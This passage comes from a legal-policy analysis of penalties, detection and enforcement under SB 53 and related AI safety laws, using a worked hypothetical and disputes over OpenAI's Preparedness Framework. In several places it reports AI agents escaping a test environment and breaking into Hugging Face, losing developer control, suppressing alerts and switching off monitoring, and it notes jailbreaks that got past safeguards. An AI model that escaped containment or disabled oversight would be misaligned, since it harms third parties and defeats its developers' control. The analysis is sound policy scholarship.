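A transparency report on a public website resembles the newspaper advertisement in *Olson*. A court would probably count at least one violation for publishing it, and additional violations only for people who read it or bought access in response. A safety summary that sales staff send to named banks and hospitals resembles Ethicon's brochures, and a court could count every copy. The invented developer would therefore risk far larger penalties by repeating its false declaration in sales material than by publishing it only on its website.

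In California's suit against OpenAI, the state is asking for $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court found exactly 80 violations, one for each incident, and held both entities liable for all of them, the maximum would be

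80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is less than half of SB 53's limit for one violation. If each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, counted as a separate violation, the total would be $3.5 million.

The $385 million fine needed in the invented case would take about 154,000 violations at the full rate against one defendant, or 77,000 if two defendants were liable for each. At the $1,250 per violation that Johnson & Johnson paid, it would take 308,000 violations by one defendant. There could not plausibly be that many testing incidents, but there could be that many misled customers. If the invented model's $2 billion in yearly revenue came from subscribers paying $240 a year each, it would have about 8.3 million subscribers, and 154,000 is less than 2% of that.

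Proof is difficult because few subscribers read a safety report before they sign up. The complaint against OpenAI alleges misleading assurances to customers and the public as well as failures in testing, so the state could ask the court to count violations by statement. The complaint does not invoke the False Advertising Law, which doubled the potential penalty for many of Ethicon's communications.

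Other states have higher penalties per violation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, a total of $385 million would require 38,500 violations.

### The constitutional limit on fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution and Article I, section 17 of California's constitution prohibit excessive fines. To decide whether a fine is excessive, California courts consider how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what penalties similar statutes impose, and whether the defendant can pay.

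Johnson & Johnson lost on three of the four factors. The trial court had found that its subsidiary Ethicon deliberately suppressed information about risks for nearly twenty years. The harm included permanent injuries, and the Court of Appeal also treated the loss of accurate information as a harm to every patient, including those whose implants worked. The final penalty was less than half of 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth, which exceeded $70.4 billion. The comparison with similar statutes favoured the company, because a federal medical device law capped civil penalties at $1 million, but this was not enough to make the fine excessive.

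A developer facing a large UCL penalty could make the same comparison with SB 53, arguing that the legislature specifically considered violations of safety frameworks and thought $1 million was enough. The mesh case suggests that a court would give this argument some weight without treating $1 million as a ceiling. The state would have more trouble with the second factor if the filter had been missing for four weeks and nobody had been harmed, although it could argue that the false report deprived customers of information they needed.

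Very large fines are easier to justify against very large companies because those companies can pay them. A $385 million fine would be just under 1% of yearly revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion a year. The UCL also directs courts to consider any of several circumstances that the parties raise, including the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets and net worth. California law thus allows a defendant's wealth to affect the penalty, while under the economic theory of deterrence it mostly should not.

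Ethicon also argued that it had no fair warning of so large a penalty. The court answered that the statutes had stated the maximum per violation for decades, and that the total was high largely because the company had made many deceptive statements. Johnson & Johnson then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. According to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*, the company contended that the threat of such penalties forces companies to settle and discourages them from speaking about their products. California replied that the penalty was only $1,250 per violation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

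### Fines that follow turnover or training cost

Legislators can avoid much of the argument over counting violations by tying the penalty to an amount that grows with the firm or its gain. The table applies the main methods to the invented developer, now assumed to have $40 billion in total revenue. Its model still brings in $2 billion of that and cost $1 billion in computing to train.

| Method | Formula | Result for this developer | Expected cost at p = 20% |
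|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap (SB 53) | $1 million × violations | $1 million for one violation | $0.2 million |
| Share of turnover (EU AI Act) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| Share of training cost (SB 1047) | 10% of computing cost, then 30% for later violations | Up to $100 million, then $300 million | $20 million, then $60 million |
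| Daily penalty (New York and Illinois, for missing disclosures) | $1,000 × days | $28,000 for four weeks | $5,600 |
| Disgorgement | Profit from the violation | $77 million | $15.4 million |
| Injunction | Daily profit × days off the market | $2.7 million a day | Depends on the length of the order |
| Officer certification (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Fixed fine and prison term for the person who signs | Up to $5 million and 20 years | Falls on the officer |

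Only the penalty set as a share of turnover exceeds the $77 million gain. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Turnover is still an imperfect measure of what a company gains from a violation. A conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue could owe up to $12 billion for an early release that earned it very little. A young company whose entire $2 billion in revenue comes from the hypothetical model could owe at most $60 million, or 3% of its turnover. Releasing the model four weeks early would earn it $77 million in profit, or 3.8% of turnover, so the violation would be profitable even if the Commission caught it every time.

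Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for the more serious violations. Ireland's data protection authority set a record under that law in 2023 when it fined Meta €1.2 billion, which was about 1.1% of the company's revenue in the previous year, or a little over a quarter of the maximum. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, roughly 6% of the maximum, and France's fined Google €50 million in 2019, about 1% of the maximum.

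At p = 20%, the early release would be unprofitable only if the invented developer expected a fine of at least 32% of the AI Act's maximum. If it were fined the same fraction of the maximum as Meta, it would pay about $336 million, slightly too little to make the release unprofitable. At Amazon's fraction, it would pay about $70 million. Data protection cases differ from AI safety cases, and these three are only the best-known examples, but a company planning a violation would consider the fines regulators actually impose as well as the statute.

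SB 1047 based its maximum fine on the cost of training. That cost plausibly tracks risk, since the most expensive models tend to be the most capable, but it tracks the developer's gain only loosely, because two models that cost the same to train can earn very different amounts. Cheaper computing also lowers the maximum fine without making a model any safer. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a cost threshold of $100 million for covered models, calculated from market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". If courts had used the same figure to set penalties, the developer's own estimate would have helped determine its maximum fine.

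### How New York's caps fell to a tenth

New York's superseded text, the New York Legislature's *New York § 1422*, set fixed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. These equal the 10% and 30% that SB 1047 would have allowed for a model at its $100 million cost threshold. The March 2026 amendment reduced New York's maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The old text also let the Attorney General seek an injunction under the act itself, but its replacement, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), provides only for civil penalties.

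The change brought New York closer to California, and Morrison Foerster notes that the amended law as a whole may be easier for companies to follow across several states. Easier compliance is a good reason to harmonise definitions and reporting duties but a weaker reason to lower fines, because a developer can publish the same framework in both states even if the fines differ.

Predictability is a better argument for the lower caps. Without a definition of a violation, a court applying the old amounts could have imposed a penalty of $10 million or $820 million for the same four weeks, depending on whether it counted the release as one violation or each day as a separate one. Johnson & Johnson's complaint about settlements would apply here too, because a developer facing that range might pay to end a weak case. The developer would also have more reason to keep its promises vague.

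Supporters of higher fines can argue that firms save too much by breaking their promises. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who said at the signing of SB 315 that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", and called it a beginning. At p = 20%, New York's old caps could deter a firm from breaking promises that cost up to $2 million to keep, or $6 million after a first violation. The new caps can do so only for promises that cost a tenth as much, so they would no longer deter a firm from skipping a promised $1 million outside evaluation.

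For the hypothetical release, lowering the penalty caps changes whether the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if a court counts each day as a separate violation. In that case, the expected penalty would be $164 million under the old caps, about twice the gain, and $16.4 million under the new ones.

### Daily penalties, disgorgement and injunctions

A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to end a violation quickly, which a single fine does not. To deter a violation, the daily penalty has to exceed the daily gain divided by the chance of being penalized. For the invented model, that is $2.7 million / 0.2, or about $13.7 million a day. The $1,000 daily penalty in New York and Illinois is adequate for a form that an employee can complete in an afternoon. A company that ignored the form for a year would owe $365,000.

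Disgorgement adjusts to the size of the gain without legislative action. California courts have been able to order it in the Attorney General's UCL cases since January 1, 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *California*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1366 analysis* specifies that only the Attorney General may seek it. SB 53's penalty section does not mention disgorgement, so the state has to bring a UCL claim to obtain it.

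Taking away the profit deters a violation only if the developer is certain to lose in court. With a 20% chance of having to repay the $77 million profit, the hypothetical developer expects to lose $15.4 million and keep the rest. Even an order to repay all four weeks' revenue, $154 million, would deter it only if the chance of repayment were at least 50%.

Disgorgement can, however, reduce the fine that the state needs. If a developer that loses in court must pay both its gain G and a fine F, it complies when

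p × (G + F) ≥ G, which is the same as F ≥ G × (1 − p)/p.

For the invented case this gives $308 million instead of $385 million. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because California's *Government Code section 12527.6* requires courts to take civil penalties and restitution into account when deciding on disgorgement. The state would also have to show how much of the profit came from releasing early. The developer would argue that it only earned the same money four weeks sooner, which would make its gain about $7.7 million.

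An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An order to withdraw the model until the filter works would cost the hypothetical developer $2.7 million in profit for each remaining day of the violation. It would also put the safeguard in place, which a fine cannot do directly. The frontier statutes do not provide for such orders, so an attorney general must use other law, as Bonta has done in seeking injunctions under the UCL.

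An injunction may come too late to stop a short violation, because the developer may have added the missing filter by the time the state notices and persuades a judge. To deter the release at p = 20%, a court would have to keep the model off the market for 140 days, five times as long as the violation. Injunctions are meant to prevent further violations, so a judge would have little reason to continue one once the filter was working. An injunction is a much stronger threat to a developer that plans to leave the filter out permanently.

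### Penalties for the officer who certifies

An employee may gain much less than the company from the same decision. The hypothetical developer earns $77 million from the early release, while the executive who approves it might receive a $500,000 bonus. A 20% chance of a personal fine of $2.5 million would be enough to cancel the executive's expected gain.

Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in writing that each periodic financial report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. None of these limits depend on the company's revenue.

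California considered a similar rule for AI. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have required a yearly certificate of compliance for many of the largest models, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. SB 53 does not require such a certificate, and the contacts named in New York's company disclosure do not have to vouch for the developer's compliance.

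A fine may be too small to deter a founder who owns much of the company. Someone with a 10% stake would gain about $7.7 million from the early release, so deterring them at p = 20% would take a fine of about $38 million. The criminal penalty is the more important part of the threat because the company might reimburse an executive for a fine, openly or through later pay, but cannot serve a prison sentence for them.

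Prosecutors would have to prove what the officer knew, and an executive in a large company may sign because subordinates have assured them the certificate is accurate. A general certificate that the developer "complied with its framework" leaves room for honest disagreement about what the framework required. An officer who had to certify that a named filter was running on the day of release would find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding later, and would have a strong personal reason to check before signing.

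Personal liability does not always depend on a certificate. In its suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the state's residents, alleging reckless and wilful conduct. In such a case, a certificate would make it easier for the state to prove exactly what the officer had declared and when.

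## How a violation is detected and proved

The example so far gives the invented developer a one-in-five chance, p, of paying a penalty for releasing its model without the promised filter. The developer pays only if somebody notices that the filter is missing, the Attorney General hears about it, and the state then obtains evidence that the developer broke a definite duty.

### Multiplying the steps

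Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone willing to speak up notices the missing filter. The news then has an 80% chance of reaching the Attorney General, who has a 70% chance of obtaining the evidence and, with the evidence in hand, a 60% chance of proving a breach. The chance of a penalty is

p = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20.

The last step is uncertain because the developer promised a "working" filter. The developer could argue that training the model to refuse dangerous requests did the filter's job. The calculation also assumes that the Attorney General sues whenever there is a case.

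If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance, p, is only 66%, and p cannot exceed the chance of the least likely step. The table uses invented probabilities to show how p changes with the wording of the promise and the source of the evidence.

| Situation | Someone notices | Attorney General learns of it | State obtains evidence | State proves a breach | p | Fine needed to offset $77 million |
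|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented case | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 20% | $385 million |
| The framework promises only "suitable safeguards" | 60% | 80% | 70% | 10% | 3.4% | $2.3 billion |
| An engineer takes documents to the Attorney General | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 54% | $143 million |
| An engineer does so, and the framework names the filter and the test it must pass | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 86% | $90 million |

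Better detection can make a $1 million fine sufficient for promises that cost less to keep, though not for this release. A developer that saves $300,000 by skipping an outside evaluation gains on average at p = 20%, when the expected fine is $200,000, and loses at p = 54%, when it is $540,000.

### What the published documents reveal

Anyone can read a developer's framework and transparency reports, so a missing document is easy to spot. A broken promise is harder to spot because the developer writes the summaries. In the invented case, the two documents contain the promise and the false claim to have kept it. The state could later use them as evidence of what the developer promised and what it declared on the day of release, but a reader could not tell from them that the filter was missing.

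Even the duty to publish a new report depends partly on the developer's judgement. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but under the act's text in AGORA, each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification counts as substantial.

A Google release in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a violation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the account of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. On February 12 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations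 still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the group inferred that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

The inference is plausible, but it comes from one side, and outsiders had only test scores and dates. Proof would have to come from Google's internal records. SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep test results. New York's law imposed one when first signed, according to Eden in *New York's RAISE Act*, but the March 2026 amendment replaced that text.

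### Reports to the state

An incident report gives the state information the public does not have. It must include the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but California's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers.

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it may never begin for a developer that monitors its models poorly. New York's 72 hours begin earlier, when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Eden, writing before the amendment, objected that companies often need days or weeks to investigate a complex incident, and that a short deadline produces incomplete reports that may later look misleading. The amended law lets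 a developer file an amended report when it learns more, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, which answers much of the objection.

A larger weakness is that SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. An earlier draft covered more, but an amendment listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee limited certain categories to events that actually cause harm. A harmless loss of control is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer, and then only under narrow conditions. The definition could therefore exclude most or all of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK, disclosed to the Attorney General's office.

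The hypothetical developer would have nothing to report either, because a missing filter becomes an incident only when somebody uses the model to cause a catastrophe.

Large developers must send the state summaries of internal risk, which could reveal a problem months before a public release. But developers write these summaries themselves and have to cover only the assessments they have carried out. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

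California's Attorney General may not see developers' summaries of internal risk. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employee reports to other state agencies, but the clause does not mention the summaries. New York's new office may share both incident reports and risk summaries with other authorities, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Both states exempt the documents from their public records laws. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be frank, but it prevents watchdogs from comparing what a developer told the state with what it told its customers.

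### Employees

An employee can help both detect a violation and prove it. The engineer who was building the filter knows that it is unfinished, can tell the Attorney General directly, and may know which messages record the decision to release.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

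The new provision probably does not cover a salesperson who learns that the filter is missing, although California's general whistleblower statute may still help. It also does not list journalists or watchdog groups among the people an employee may safely tell. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must first be willing to risk their career by reporting.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. A warning sent this way creates a record of what senior people knew and when. In the invented case, though, a quarterly report might reach the board well after the developer had added the filter.

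From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employee reports, without names. A rising number of reports would suggest that the reporting channel works. A very low number could mean either that developers keep their promises or that their staff are afraid to report.

### Outsiders and complaints

Outside researchers can test a released model. A researcher who asked the hypothetical model for help with a biological weapon might get a detailed answer and conclude that the filter was missing.

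That answer would be weak evidence in court, because real filters often fail. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, that testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards across many tasks. The invented model could likewise have given a dangerous answer because its filter was running but missed one request. Only the developer's own records could show whether the filter was running.

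California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has tried to reduce the state's dependence on outsiders. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new laws.

New York City's law on hiring software shows what can happen when an agency waits for complaints. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

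The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or has decided that it does not apply. For this reason, the study uses the term "null compliance" instead of "non-compliance".

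The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in the period under review. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were misdirected. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were genuine, the department had caught about 6% of them.

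Job applicants rarely know that software has ranked them, so they have little basis for a complaint. People at risk from a dangerous AI model are in the same position. But violations of SB 53 are easier to detect in another respect, because Local Law 144 covers a great many employers, while SB 53's main duties cover a handful of famous companies. Watchdogs and reporters can read every document those companies publish, and in February 2026 one such reading led to a public accusation of violating SB 53.

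### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A table lists the threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards.

For a High cybersecurity model, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, and it sets no further condition. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

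The risk column describes models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and other technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing it without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

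OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy. In the system card, it wrote that it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for internal use of every High cybersecurity model. It said it had meant them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

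Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the explanation, writing that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of either admitting that it had not followed its plan or updating the plan before the release. The documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

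The wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation, but not decisively. The safeguards column, where a reader would look for requirements, has no exception for models without long-range autonomy. However, the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk they most obviously address involves long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, concluded that a High cybersecurity model would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, as the Midas Project argues.

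OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also mixed. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in one set of simulated attacks, and US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

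The two sides barely disagreed about the safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. In terms of the four steps, the Midas Project had noticed the problem, the press had made it public, and OpenAI had published much of the evidence itself. The chance of a penalty depended almost entirely on whether a court would find that OpenAI had breached a definite duty.

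No court has done so. California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally stay silent in this way, which protects companies from unproven suspicions. But the silence also meant that other developers could not learn from the case whether the state shared the Midas Project's reading.

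### After the Hugging Face attack

The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that in February OpenAI had excused the missing safeguards by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and that the models behind the attack clearly had it (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The attack weakens that excuse for any model released after these two, but it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is an older model.

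Johnston, Calvin and others also argued that the new models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for doubt, because one route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold met, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

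In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated largely from 2023. It also called on California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that one expert suspected stricter rules would also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

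The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that when the state sued in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The suit is based on more general law, so it may not decide what the framework required in February.

The state still depends heavily on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had worked constructively with his office. The developer may also miss some violations. In October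 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

### A standard the developer writes and can rewrite

Under SB 53, the developer writes most of the rule that a court would judge its conduct against, whereas in an ordinary safety case somebody else writes the rule. The developer also decides how to test whether a model has crossed a threshold and runs the test, and it gains from vague wording at each stage.

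A developer's framework can set thresholds far higher than those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because it does not have to use the statute's thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, focuses on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, although OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address smaller harms.

Pressure can also influence a developer's assessment of its own model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, has described enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, because the policy would otherwise have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes this account and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

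Precise promises are much easier to check. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit, so xAI had to argue that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. California could not have sought a penalty under SB 53, which was not yet in force. In a similar case today, a court would have much less to interpret than in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

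A developer can avoid that exposure by keeping its precise promises out of the legally binding document. Gallagher alleges that Anthropic did this shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate, much less detailed framework for legal compliance and left its precise commitments in its voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped that policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 does not require a company to justify withdrawing a commitment that was never in its legal framework.

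Gallagher writes for an advocacy group and selected cases in which companies fell short, so the article cannot show how often developers keep their promises. No one else has a good measure either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of their compliance were still limited.

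Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best safeguards. A rule that required a particular filter could be obsolete within a year. The law could keep this flexibility without being vague about whether a safeguard is in place. It could let a developer choose its own filter but require it to name the filter, the test the filter must pass and the date by which it must work.

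Legislators could also borrow a rule from contract law, where courts often read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but has no rule for interpreting a developer's framework. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to find and fix the ambiguity in its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Honest mistakes and the good-faith exception

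A developer that misreads its own framework may also publish a false statement that it followed the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception, which legislators added by amendment, can excuse that statement.

The exception requires both good faith, which depends on what the people responsible actually believed, and reasonableness, which depends on whether somebody in their position should have believed it. If an executive at the invented developer had signed off the transparency report because the engineers assured her that the filter was running, she would have acted in good faith. Her belief might still be unreasonable if the company had no procedure for checking. In the case as first described, the developer knew that the filter was unfinished, so the exception would not help it.

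The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be a harder test. OpenAI announced near the start of its system card that it was "activating associated safeguards" for a High cybersecurity model, but explained only much later in the card which ones it considered unnecessary. Its open discussion of the ambiguity is evidence of good faith, but also shows that OpenAI knew before the release that its framework could be read as requiring more safeguards. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI reasonably relied on the narrower reading, which was also more convenient for it.

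A successful defence would remove only one of the two violations, leaving the failure to follow the framework. It would still help the developer, because a finding of honest error damages its reputation less than a finding of deceit.

SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith. Under its retaliation provisions, by contrast, once an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to how the developer treated them, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons. If the Attorney General has to disprove good faith, the state will need internal messages that show what people believed at the time of release, and this evidence is among the hardest to obtain from outside the company.

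## Enforcement by attorneys general

A state attorney general can demand a developer's records before filing a lawsuit, sue without showing that anyone has lost money, and ask a judge to order the company to change how it works. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General may sue for the penalties, so if the office does not sue a developer that violates its framework, no customer, employee or competitor can recover them instead.

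### From a complaint to a judgment

A case usually begins with a complaint or a public incident. The attorney general's office cannot make anyone come forward at this point, so it relies on employees, researchers, journalists and competitors. Even on the day California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, his office was asking anyone with relevant information to get in touch, according to the Los Angeles Times.

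Staff can then read what the developer has published and ask it questions, but the developer has no duty to answer informal ones. If it does answer, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk could itself violate SB 53.

Informal pressure sometimes works. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California Attorney General Rob Bonta spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he was "encouraged" and thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes. But Bonta had no legal order to enforce if the company slowed down.

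The office's first real power is the investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents, testimony or written answers. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General issue one before any lawsuit and without a judge's permission. A company can resist by objecting that the demand is too broad, claiming that documents are privileged, blacking out passages or delivering records slowly. The office then has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Stalling is easiest at this stage because the state doesn't know which documents the company has.

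An attorney general and a company can negotiate at any time. Delay usually helps the company, which keeps its profits while memories fade. In 2025 delay hurt OpenAI, because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let its corporate restructuring go ahead. They wrote to its board that the plan "is subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the restructuring later that year under a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report, the terms included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. An attorney general rarely has such leverage over a developer that began as an ordinary company.

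If talks fail, the office files a complaint setting out what it believes happened and which laws it believes the company broke. The company can ask the judge to throw out any claim that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Claims that survive go to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. The judge can punish a party that holds back evidence, so stalling is riskier than it was under the subpoena.

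Most cases end in a settlement. The state gets money or promises quickly, but the company usually admits nothing, the public may never see the evidence, and other developers get no ruling on what the law requires. A judgment provides that ruling, but slowly. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh in 2016, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2022. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

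### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. A Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, describes the case as the first by any state over the cyberattacks.

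One of the state's two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), is that OpenAI's statements about safety misled customers and the public. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while deliberately removing or leaving out the safeguards it builds into its public models. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He further accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies.

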